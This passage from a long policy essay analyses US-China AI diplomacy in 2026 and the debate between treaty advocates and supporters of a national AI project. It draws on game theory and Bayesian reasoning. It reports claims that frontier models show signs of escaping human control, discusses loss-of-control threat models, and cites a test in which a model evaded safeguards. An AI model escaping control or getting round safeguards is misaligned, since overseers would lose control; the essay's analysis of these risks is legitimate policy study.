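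| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Minimal guardrails, left undefined; humans involved in military decisions | More communication on safety risks; AI must stay under human control |

If Bessent is right, the Shenzhen pledge extended the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to other uses of force. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes him giving two versions of the pledge. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The second would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a general had ordered the attack, while the first apparently would not. Until the Chinese government publishes its own version, the Shenzhen pledge is weaker evidence than September's matching texts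 that the two governments can agree.

### Why a hotline is not arms control

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the September steps as confidence-building measures. Unlike arms control, which restrains what a state may build or use, the dialogue and the incident channel would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power between them. They also have no means of verification or enforcement. They could still lower the chance that an accident or a misreading turns into a conflict.

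Lonergan looks to the Cold War for guidance on such measures. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that summer, but even with the hotline in place, they built long-range missiles without agreed limits until 1972. A channel can also fail to get the two sides talking. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined the American defence secretary's request for a call.

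How much should the September agreement change someone's mind about a halt? Jonas, the sceptic who doubted that the two governments would agree on terms, gave agreement a chance of 0.25. Suppose that governments able to agree on a halt would have had a 95% chance of agreeing on a dialogue and a channel by now, and that governments unable to do so would still have had a 70% chance, because talking is cheap. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

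(0.25 × 0.95) / (0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.70) ≈ 0.31

Jonas's overall estimate of feasibility rises from 0.20 to 0.25. Maria, who mainly doubted enforcement, would raise her estimate of the chance of agreement from 0.50 to 0.58, but her overall estimate only from 0.20 to 0.23. These numbers are invented, but the changes will be small whenever both kinds of government would probably have signed.

A report made through the channel would be more informative than the channel's creation. Suppose one government reported a serious and embarrassing accident, and that such a report was three times as likely if the governments could agree on a halt as if they couldn't. Jonas's estimate of the chance of agreement would rise to 0.58, and his overall estimate to 0.47. The report would also be slight evidence about verification, because it would show that a government was willing to reveal something its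 rival might not have found.

### Why the two governments say they are talking

In May, Bessent told CNBC that China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that he did not think there would be talks if China were leading. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, also reports Bessent's plan to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the guardrails and then spread them worldwide.

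If Bessent is right, the chance of agreement depends on the American lead, and export controls that protect the lead also protect the talks. But the same reasoning makes a lasting limit harder to imagine. A country that accepts a limit because it is behind has less reason to keep it after catching up, and a leader that sees its lead as the basis of cooperation will resist any limit that lets its rival close the gap. Bessent's claim is also hard to test, because the United States has led for as long as the two governments have talked.

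Bessent has given other reasons that don't depend on who is ahead. In May he said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In September he said it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. According to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026), he has also suggested later talks could cover autonomous AI agents that nobody can control. Two evenly matched governments might still share an interest in preventing accidents with such agents.

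Chinese officials present the talks as part of a more stable relationship with the United States and as a contribution to global governance. After the September summit, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, and repeated China's view that the United Nations should have a central role. China was concerned about military AI before the talks began. Lonergan cites a 2021 official position paper in which China warned of strategic miscalculation and escalating conflicts. She adds that Beijing also treats AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's own security, a danger Washington does not want to reduce.

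In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*. The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calling this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The warning is more convincing in a journal that explains policy to party members than it would be in a speech to foreigners. It is evidence of perceived risk, and it makes a serious Chinese attempt at agreement somewhat more likely. However, China is behind in AI and might gain from a limit even if it weren't afraid, so the essay can't show whether fear or strategic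 gain would matter more in a negotiation.

Chinese commentators also distrust American warnings about AI. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI development to slow down and warned about Chinese dominance. *AI Safety*, a collection of comments from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), reports that Chinese state media denounced a "Cold War playbook" (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026). A slowdown combined with chip controls could easily look to Beijing like a way to make the American lead permanent. Neither Bessent's talk of spreading American values nor the timing of the latest controls would ease that suspicion. Washington announced the controls on 16 November, three days before the leaders met. They restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

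The Shenzhen meeting went ahead anyway, which suggests that both governments can keep talking about AI while they fight over chips. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new controls to test the limits of this. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Hopeful and doubtful readings

The experts who watched these summits mostly expected the same kind of agreement. Kevin Allison, one of the CEPA fellows, predicted on 21 September that the Washington summit would produce at best a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks. Within a week the governments had announced a dialogue and a hotline, matching the best outcome he thought possible.

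Singer was more hopeful in May, but he didn't expect a grand bargain either and didn't want one. He wanted a narrow conversation about testing models for extreme risks, including how to organise "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave. He was hopeful mainly because Chinese researchers had begun to take those risks seriously. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for them, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's. Bessent's plan to share testing methods is close to what Singer recommended.

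Singer and Allison therefore disagree less about what Washington and Beijing will sign than about how useful it would be. Singer thinks shared testing methods would be useful by themselves, because a dangerous model could cause harm anywhere. Someone who wants a halt could agree with that and still see almost no progress toward one. Singer also opposes a "chips for safety" trade, in which the United States would relax export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. That trade may become harder to exclude from negotiations now that officials discuss AI in the same consultations as tariffs.

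Other CEPA fellows give different reasons to doubt that cooperation is feasible. Allison says the two governments define risk differently, which makes it harder to agree on terms. James Lewis says China's earlier commitments to the United States have mostly come to nothing, and Elly Rostoum recalls a deal from the mid-2010s to stop hacking each other that, if it was ever effective, no longer is. Both points raise doubts about enforcement. Emily Otto is more hopeful. She argues that the two countries have common ground on control because either would rush to stop an AI that was improving itself in a catastrophic direction. But even with that shared interest, if they acted only once the danger was obvious, it might be too late for an agreement.

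Before the September summit, the Atlantic Council took a middle position in *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), adding "Don't count them out either."

Asia Society attributes much of the difficulty to bureaucracy. In both the United States and China, it argues, authority over frontier models and the expertise to test them belong to different people. The main American centre of expertise is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Leading developers voluntarily let it evaluate their models, but it has no power to stop a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations. China has several ministries with an interest in AI but no body with clear authority to judge frontier risks.

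This gap makes an agreement harder to reach and to verify. Negotiators need to define a dangerous capability before they can limit it, and a government that can't test its own companies' models can hardly judge a rival's claims about a foreign one. The gap differs from distrust because either government could give an expert body more money and authority without the other's permission, and a serious attempt at an agreement would include doing so. Asia Society's evidence is therefore a better reason to expect slow progress than to think an agreement infeasible. Asia Society predicts one or two years of work, leading to a mix of technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures.

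Asia Society thinks biological, radiological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest subject to start with, since neither the United States nor China wants such capabilities to spread. The American government already has some experience in this area. Since April 2024, the nuclear security agency within the Department of Energy and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting. Cybersecurity is more urgent but also more sensitive, because American officials accuse China of hacking critical infrastructure and copying American models.

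### Agreements beyond Washington and Beijing

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The Paris Call shows that some governments and leading developers can agree on principles, which was already fairly clear. It offers little evidence about whether governments could agree to limit frontier AI, because the United States and China, which have most of the world's compute, did not sign, and the signatories made no commitment specific enough for an inspector to detect a violation.

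Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera (2026) in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Independent oversight would be a step toward verification, but his call does not commit any state to it. The proposal also faces an older dispute about who should write the rules. China wants the United Nations to have the central role, while Geopolitechs notes that the United States did not endorse that approach at the time of the Geneva talks. The two governments would have to agree on where to negotiate a global framework before they could decide what it should limit.

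## How does feasibility divide treaty advocates from supporters of a national project?

People who expect superintelligence to end in catastrophe want far more than a dialogue and an incident channel. Some want governments to ban superintelligence everywhere, while others want the American government to build it before China can. Both groups reason from the danger to a policy, and their reasoning depends partly on beliefs about cooperation.

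### The case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue for a ban in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, they answer the obvious objection. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. With anything like today's methods, a superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone, including its builders.
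2. A government that understood this would gain nothing by building one and would want everybody else to stop.
3. The leading governments can come to understand it.
4. *(Feasibility)* Governments that want a ban can agree on one, check it, and enforce it against the few that refuse.
5. So governments should ban superintelligence worldwide.

Perceived feasibility assumes that governments seriously attempt cooperation, so only premise 4 is strictly about feasibility. Premise 3 is about whether they will ever make the attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly for the first three premises and expect these to provide much of the support for the fourth. They think leaders who expect themselves and their children to die will sincerely keep a treaty and help enforce it, so inspectors would be needed mainly for governments that hadn't understood the danger.

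*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) relies on the same second premise, that no country has an interest in AI that could wipe out humanity. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI, the lead author of the draft treaty, argued that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over rivals, but a superintelligence that its makers can't control would kill them too. If he is right, countries should be less tempted to cheat on a treaty than they were in the Cold War.

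Someone who is nearly certain of premise 1 hardly needs premise 4. At a 98% chance of catastrophe, with the decision model's other numbers unchanged, an agreement is worth seeking if it has a little over a 1% chance of working. A treaty advocate can therefore be very pessimistic about diplomacy and still consistently demand a treaty.

### Leaders who don't share the fear

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some governments might see the odds differently. A leader who thought AI had a 95% chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to try to build it. Under the earlier condition for cheating on a rival that holds back, that leader would cheat unless they considered doom more than 19 times as bad as winning was good.

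A leader who accepts the danger but trusts their own scientists is a harder case for treaty advocates. Suppose two leaders each put the risk from their own project at 5% and the risk from their rival's at 60%. Both would sincerely describe superintelligence as terribly dangerous, but their fear would give each a reason to stop the other and finish first. Shared fear makes governments willing to agree only if each also fears what its own laboratories might build.

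Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a coalition could change an unconvinced leader's incentives. If the United States, China, Russia and other powers made clear that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives, even that leader would probably not try. They accept that coalition members might have to use military force, and cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

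This is a reasonable answer for a small or middling country. It fails if the doubter governs the United States or China, because the coalition can't easily coerce either country and needs both. The other nuclear example is that North Korea has never used its bombs because it knows that nobody would win a nuclear war. This example also has limits, because North Korea did build the bombs, in defiance of international law, and with superintelligence the dangerous step is building it.

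In September 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government, the two that matter most, seemed close to premise 3. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer 2026) reports that President Trump had indicated he was not interested in slowing AI, and that the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed an American executive's call to do so as "fearmongering." Singer thinks the Chinese reaction reflected geopolitics and may change as Chinese companies see signs of danger in their own models. The *Qiushi* essay published two months later contained a warning about human survival, which suggests he may be right. There has also been some movement at the UN. According to *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform*, a forum thread, France persuaded the Security Council to treat loss of control over AI as a matter of international peace and security for the first time.

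Someone may fear AI and still suspect that a treaty would lead the weaker side to lose. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts an exchange with a counterpart in Beijing that suggests this view. When told that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

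Scher acknowledges two obstacles. People do not yet see AI as they see chemical weapons, and far more money is at stake than in earlier bans. The 1987 Montreal Protocol ended a market in ozone-destroying chemicals worth around $10 billion, while investors valued Nvidia alone at $4 trillion when he spoke. The comparison is loose because the first figure measures sales and the second measures a company's market value, but the difference is still enormous.

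*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the book's website, opens with the parties declaring their alarm that superintelligence would kill everyone. A government that doubted this could hardly sign sincerely. The draft's notes also advise against starting with smaller steps that leave research running, because the danger may not become much clearer before it is too late, a situation Scher compares to driving towards a cliff in fog. The drawback is that a government unsure whether treaties work would have to accept the most demanding one before seeing a milder one succeed.

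### The case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner (2024) accepts that failure to control superintelligence could easily be catastrophic. He also thinks that researchers can solve the problem, given enough time and care. His argument has this structure:

1. Superintelligence will arrive within years and give its owner a decisive military and economic advantage.
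2. China will compete for it, and will steal it unless American security improves greatly.
3. Private companies can't protect it, make it safe under pressure, or be trusted to command it.
4. *(Feasibility)* No treaty with China would hold during the race, because breaking it would be too easy and too tempting.
5. So the American government should take charge, get there first, and use its lead to make the technology safe.

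If we reverse premise 4, the other three no longer support a race. Both countries might prefer not to build a decisive weapon that a rival could steal and that nobody yet knows how to control. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 4, but Aschenbrenner gives it very little space and calls the idea of a safety treaty fanciful. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum essay, argues that he is too pessimistic about international collaboration and gives too little thought to a pause.

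In *The Project*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects some form of state project by 2027 or 2028. Companies might merge their efforts and work with the government much as Boeing works with the Pentagon, with a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site, but he doesn't expect literal nationalisation. A lead would serve safety, he argues, because a country well ahead would have time to delay. He imagines officials deciding whether to postpone a training run by three months because of ambiguous safety tests, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the model. He isn't confident that a government would handle this well, but he calls a government project "the only sane" option.

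Aschenbrenner thinks some limits could work. He wants the United States to lead in creating a non-proliferation regime for superintelligence and to enforce it, if necessary, against countries such as Russia, North Korea and Iran. But he doubts that a limit binding both the United States and China would work while either could still win the race. His position resembles the realists' worry that one side could break out of an agreement and gain a decisive lead.

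In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The commission called for multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and top defence priority for their supplies. It did not mention loss of control in the recommendation or explain why an agreement would fail. The same proposal could come from someone who isn't afraid of AI or from someone who is very afraid of it but has given up on treaties, so we can infer little from it about how dangerous the commissioners thought AI was or whether they thought a treaty was feasible.

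### Keeping the lead in 2026

By 2026 much of the argument had shifted from a government takeover to protecting the lead that private American companies already have. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a prevailing view, shared by Republicans and Democrats, that the United States can't afford to lose the AI race and that regulation must not hold it back. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a detailed case for staying ahead. Amodei's own estimate of the risk shows that the company does not dismiss the danger.

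Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China in AI by 2028. It recommends tighter export controls, wider adoption of American AI, and action against distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese models are still only months behind, which Anthropic attributes to talented researchers, smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation.

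Anthropic gives two reasons for wanting a lead. The political reason is that powerful AI might let dictators carry out surveillance and repression without the people they have always needed to do it. The safety reason is that a close race would push companies to release models sooner and make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year. In an American government test that used a common method of evading safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

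Its premise about feasibility is that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. This fits Bessent's claim that China is talking because it is behind. Both have the same weakness, since a large lead could make it easier to exchange information but harder to agree on a lasting limit.

Anthropic also says that "race" is misleading because the competition has no finish line. If that is true, a breakout would not end the competition, and the institutionalist argument for lasting agreements becomes stronger. But elsewhere the company expects a lead in compute to become a durable lead in AI as models help to build their successors. The more weight a reader gives this second claim, the less likely it will seem that the two countries could agree on a limit.

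McGuire, who recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure, also takes AI's dangers seriously and describes modern models as the most powerful hacking weapons ever made. He was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia during the first Trump administration, which left a missile treaty it accused Russia of violating. He mainly doubts that Beijing would keep its word.

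Some critics question whether there is a race to win. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. However, outsiders can't observe debates inside the Chinese government. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* acknowledges that scholars must infer Beijing's intentions from public messages and changes in its rules. It also cites Xi's 2018 order to occupy the "high ground" in critical AI technologies.

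Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down misread Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, when it had fewer. If Vagle is right, the United States could try for an agreement, fail, and still have a good chance of staying ahead, which makes the attempt more attractive in the decision model. Anthropic's figures on chips partly support Vagle's argument, but its account of smuggling and distillation does not.

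### Deterrence and economic pressure

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of restraint that needs no treaty. They argue that a state can sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, first with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Since each side knows this, neither should make the attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

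Deterrence of this kind requires no signed agreement, the first of the three steps in perceived feasibility. States verify by spying and enforce by sabotage. This approach should appeal to Jonas, who doubted that the two governments would agree on terms, but Maria, who doubted that anyone would punish a superpower, has no reason to prefer it to a treaty.

Suppose a state had a 60% chance of noticing a secret project in time, and then a 70% chance of stopping it. A breakout would still succeed 58% of the time. With the earlier payoffs for the repeated game, patient governments could sustain restraint at that success rate if victory was worth 5 a round, but not if it was worth 10. Sabotage could also start a war. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* calls the result a profoundly uneasy balance and treats it as a reason to negotiate a treaty. A country might also mistake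 an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance, especially if the two sides had never agreed on what counted as one.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib want a treaty but think getting one will take pressure. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, they argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that the rational American response was collaboration. By October 2026, they were arguing in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one.

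Their proposal assumes that a government can make agreement more likely by making refusal more expensive. It depends less on Beijing's goodwill than Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal does, since a government that doubted the danger could still sign to protect its exports. But a government that signed only because of the threat would have a reason to cheat or leave once it depended less on American trade, so the agreement might not last.

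China can also retaliate. In ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a contributor warned that Washington's repeated 90-day tariff pauses were losing credibility as leverage while American officials were also trying to secure Chinese minerals and magnets. For a threat to throttle trade to work, the United States must be able to keep up the restrictions for longer than China can withstand them.

### Plan A

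In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that sets out a detailed plan for a deal. The scenario is a recommendation to governments, called Plan A, and not a forecast. Kokotajlo calls it the least bad plan he knows of, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The plan recommends a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026), in which companies in several countries would keep building more capable AI, but slowly.

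In the scenario, the United States and China make their deal in 2029. They gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities until 2035, pause at about the level of the best human experts, and build superintelligence only in 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030. During the pause, large numbers of expert-level AIs work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the aims people intend.

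Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the Plan A scenario, explains its assumptions in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The scenario stipulates that the American government makes wise choices, but other governments have to behave believably. Plan A therefore assumes that the United States will attempt an agreement and argues that the rest could plausibly follow. China agrees partly because it shares American worries and partly because it is losing, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

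Neither side would have to trust the other, because they would track AI chips and gather them in data centres open to inspection, as in MIRI's draft treaty. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of the chips, and that a side that cheated with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It also estimates that the necessary monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare, which is less time than several of the verification studies expect.

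Gan presents the model of a pause as a test that agreements such as Plan A must pass. Plan A's pause would last 60 months, compared with 18.9 in Gan's main example. But in that example a country that is behind resumes its whole programme, while Plan A would leave both countries with the same models and few hidden chips. Gan finds that an agreement between equals holds only if a cheater would need at least the critical window, about seven months, to build a decisive lead.

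Whether Plan A passes depends heavily on how accurately chips are counted. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of the computing power used for research, and a full-speed programme uses half its chips for research. A cheat that hid 1.5% of its chips and used them all for research would work at about 17% of full speed. If a lead worth two months of full-speed work were decisive, the cheat would need nearly a year to build it, and the deal could hold. If it hid 10%, it would need only about four and a half months, and the deal would fail.

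The plan also deals with relative gains. Alexander's example is an American economy growing by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. If the two economies started at the same size, the American one would be about nine times as large after ten years, and the United States could crush its rival. Both governments would therefore confine the fastest growth to special zones that each could monitor. That may reassure Beijing, but it would require an American president to hold back growth so that China could keep up.

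In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks the plan breaks down over what it offers China: access to algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up, and a place near the frontier. He argues that these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject, and that Beijing would see a deal that preserved American dominance as containment. Better inspection does not solve this bargaining problem, which Fearon described.

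Plan A also has critics who want to go further. Some people who responded to the announcement preferred the scenario's Plan S, a halt of more than 25 years. They are more worried about alignment, but a longer halt also requires more faith that the treaty will last. Plan A expects any deal to collapse eventually, so it aims to make use of the time within about a decade. Alexander points out that the nuclear arms limits between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades and that the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme barely lasted two years.

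One exchange under the AI Futures Project's announcement concerned what would happen if somebody found a way to build superintelligence on very few chips, and only the American and Chinese governments knew it. Each could then run a superintelligence in secret without the other noticing. A commenter observed that the deal would last only if both governments were so convinced of the danger that they refused to use the method even unobserved. Inspection could make up for a lack of conviction before such a method was found, but afterward the deal would depend entirely on the sincere fear that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

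### Preparing for a crisis

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thinks that almost all this planning comes at the wrong time. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, written before the 2026 summits, he argues that agreeing on rules before powerful AI arrives is "nearly impossible." Chatham House gives some of the same reasons, such as the secrets that inspection would expose, but two of his are different.

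Governments disagree about how much AI matters. When the Biden administration sorted the world into three tiers for access to advanced chips, India and much of the European Union had good reason to bargain hard over their tiers. Leicht saw little sign that they did, and concluded that their diplomats had not grasped what was at stake. Governments that value AI so differently will make very different concessions to reach an agreement about it.

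The second is that governments' views would change during the talks. The EU's AI Act began as technical legislation about consumer products. When AI became politically important, heads of government took over, reopened compromises that officials had reached, and nearly stopped the law from passing. Leicht expects the same in any long negotiation, since each new AI capability would change what governments feared or wanted. By this reasoning, even an ideal draft might be out of date before anyone signed it.

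He recommends preparing for moments when countries' interests suddenly align. He notes that the naval powers limited their fleets in 1922 only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. For AI, the trigger might be an engineered pathogen or the spread of superintelligence to a rogue state. Leaders would need short, modular texts that they could adopt at short notice, and countries likely to mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar, would need to understand AI beforehand. He warns that rushed diplomacy can go badly, as it did at Versailles in 1919.

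Leicht's advice makes sense if the first serious disaster is one that governments survive and understand. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that it may not be. Diplomacy that waits for a disaster also needs tools that take years to build, so governments would have to prepare tested inspection equipment in advance as well as draft treaties. The September dialogue partly fits Leicht's expectations, because it came out of trade bargaining between two leaders. It also came before any catastrophe, but this is hardly evidence against him because it committed the two governments to so little.

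Leicht takes the danger seriously. In the September interview with Singer, he said that safety measures kept failing and that almost as much risk would remain if even one major developer refused to slow down. He thought companies would first have to agree on a standard and a way to check compliance, and the American government would then have to enforce the standard and take it to other countries. The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), wanted officials to start on the international part at once by raising a slowdown in that month's dialogue.

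### Sorting the positions

People who see little danger also differ about cooperation. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. They consider catastrophic loss of control a highly speculative risk and think that limits on who may build powerful AI would be hard to enforce. In September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry publicly played down the danger but supported dialogue and global rules.

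| | Thinks states could make cooperation work | Doubts that a binding limit would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Takes catastrophe seriously | Yudkowsky and Soares: a worldwide ban. AI Futures Project: a verified slowdown | Aschenbrenner: a government project. McGuire: pressure and narrow talks. Leicht: preparation for a crisis |
| Sees little danger, or says so | Chinese foreign ministry, as Leicht and Singer report its reaction: dialogue, but no slowdown | Narayanan and Kapoor: making society more resilient |

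The Chinese entry is the least certain, because the ministry may have played down the danger as a bargaining tactic and the cooperation it favoured was much less demanding than a halt. Guessing people's beliefs from the policies they support can also put them in the wrong cell. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, criticised Plan A and dismissed the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Those views place them in the bottom row but don't show whether they think a treaty could work.

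People in the same cell of the table can support different policies. Aschenbrenner, McGuire and Leicht all doubt that a binding limit would hold, but only Aschenbrenner concludes that the government should build superintelligence. The table omits their views on China's speed, the competence of governments, and the chance of a warning before disaster. *AI 2040* includes a similar choice. According to SmarterX, its 2028 presidential candidates divide between Plan A, a Plan B that fights China with an American-led coalition, and a Plan C that uses up the American lead.

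The classification works best on the dispute between Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner. Both are former OpenAI employees who expect superintelligence soon, think it could easily escape control, and believe researchers could probably solve the problem with enough time. Kokotajlo would get that time from a deal with China, while Aschenbrenner expects any deal to break and would get it from a lead over China. Convincing evidence that inspectors could find 98.5% of the world's chips should therefore make Aschenbrenner much more supportive of Plan A, and evidence that they would miss 10% should make Kokotajlo less supportive.

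Yudkowsky and Aschenbrenner, whom people often present as the two poles of the debate, disagree about whether treaties are feasible and also about whether anyone could control a superintelligence in the time a lead would provide. If Yudkowsky became as pessimistic about treaties as Aschenbrenner is, he would still have no reason to support a national project, because he expects it to kill everyone.

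Another reason Plan A and Anthropic's *2028* differ is that Plan A would end with China level with the United States in AI, while *2028* presents a nearly level China as the scenario to avoid. Part of this disagreement is about safety. Anthropic fears that a close race makes companies careless, and a verified deal would remove that pressure. But Anthropic is also concerned about what the Chinese Communist Party would do with equally powerful AI, at home and abroad, and even flawless inspection of training runs would not remove that concern.

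In the decision model, changing the value of a shared outcome can reverse the adviser's choice. At a 30% risk of catastrophe, the adviser with q = 0.75 favoured an agreement when the shared outcome was worth 0.8. If the adviser comes to think that sharing the frontier with the Communist Party is worth only 0.6, the threshold rises from 0.62 to 0.95. The adviser then prefers to race, even though their beliefs about the danger of AI and the chances of a treaty haven't changed.

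## Can doubt about cooperation make cooperation fail?

Aschenbrenner wants the American government to race partly because he expects any treaty with China to break down. A Chinese adviser who expected the same of a treaty with the United States would advise Beijing to race. Each would then feel vindicated when the other country raced, even if both governments had wanted to stop.

### The assurance game

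The table shows illustrative payoffs for an assurance game, in which each side holds back only if it expects the other to. Each cell lists the row state's payoff first.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Race | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

These payoffs are the same as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, except that racing against a restrained rival is now worth 3 instead of 5, perhaps because the state fears losing control of its own AI. A state that is sure its rival will hold back therefore does better by holding back too.

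Let p be the probability a government assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so holding back is better only if p is above 2/3. If both governments put p at 0.6, both race and get 2, but if both put it at 0.7, both hold back and get 4. The technology, the inspectors and the governments' aims are the same in both cases, so expectations alone decide the outcome. A government with no idea what its rival will do might put p at 0.5, and it would then race.

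The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of how such expectations affect rivals. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, starts from the problem that measures one state takes for its own safety tend to make others less safe. He argues that cooperation is more likely when each side expects it from the other, and also when the payoffs favour it. Let R be the payoff for mutual restraint, T for racing against a restrained rival, P for a mutual race and S for restraint while the rival races. The threshold for p is then

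(P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

Changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in the direction Jervis recommends lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. For example, inspections might raise S from 0 to 1 by giving a betrayed state time to restart its own programme.

A government also has to guess how much its rival trusts it. Suppose it is 90% sure that the rival prefers mutual restraint, but sees only a 70% chance that such a rival feels confident enough to hold back. The chance that the rival holds back is then 63%, just below the threshold, so the government races. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint could therefore race anyway.

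Doubt can also make an agreement harder to carry out. Governments that consider a treaty hopeless have little reason to pay for inspection equipment, and without that equipment everyone has more reason to doubt the treaty. Public language may add to the problem. A 2026 commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, argues that talk of an AI "race" makes speed the priority, makes sharing information politically sensitive and increases mistrust. This argument suits a Chinese institution, since China is behind and would benefit if the leader slowed down. But GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an American survey experiment, suggests that framing does matter. People who had read about the risks of an arms race agreed more with cooperating with China than with investing in military AI.

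### How rivals come to trust each other

Andrew Kydd's 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A government can believe this of a rival it dislikes. In the game above, a government would need to be two-thirds sure that its rival preferred mutual restraint before holding back itself, assuming that every rival with that preference could be relied on to hold back.

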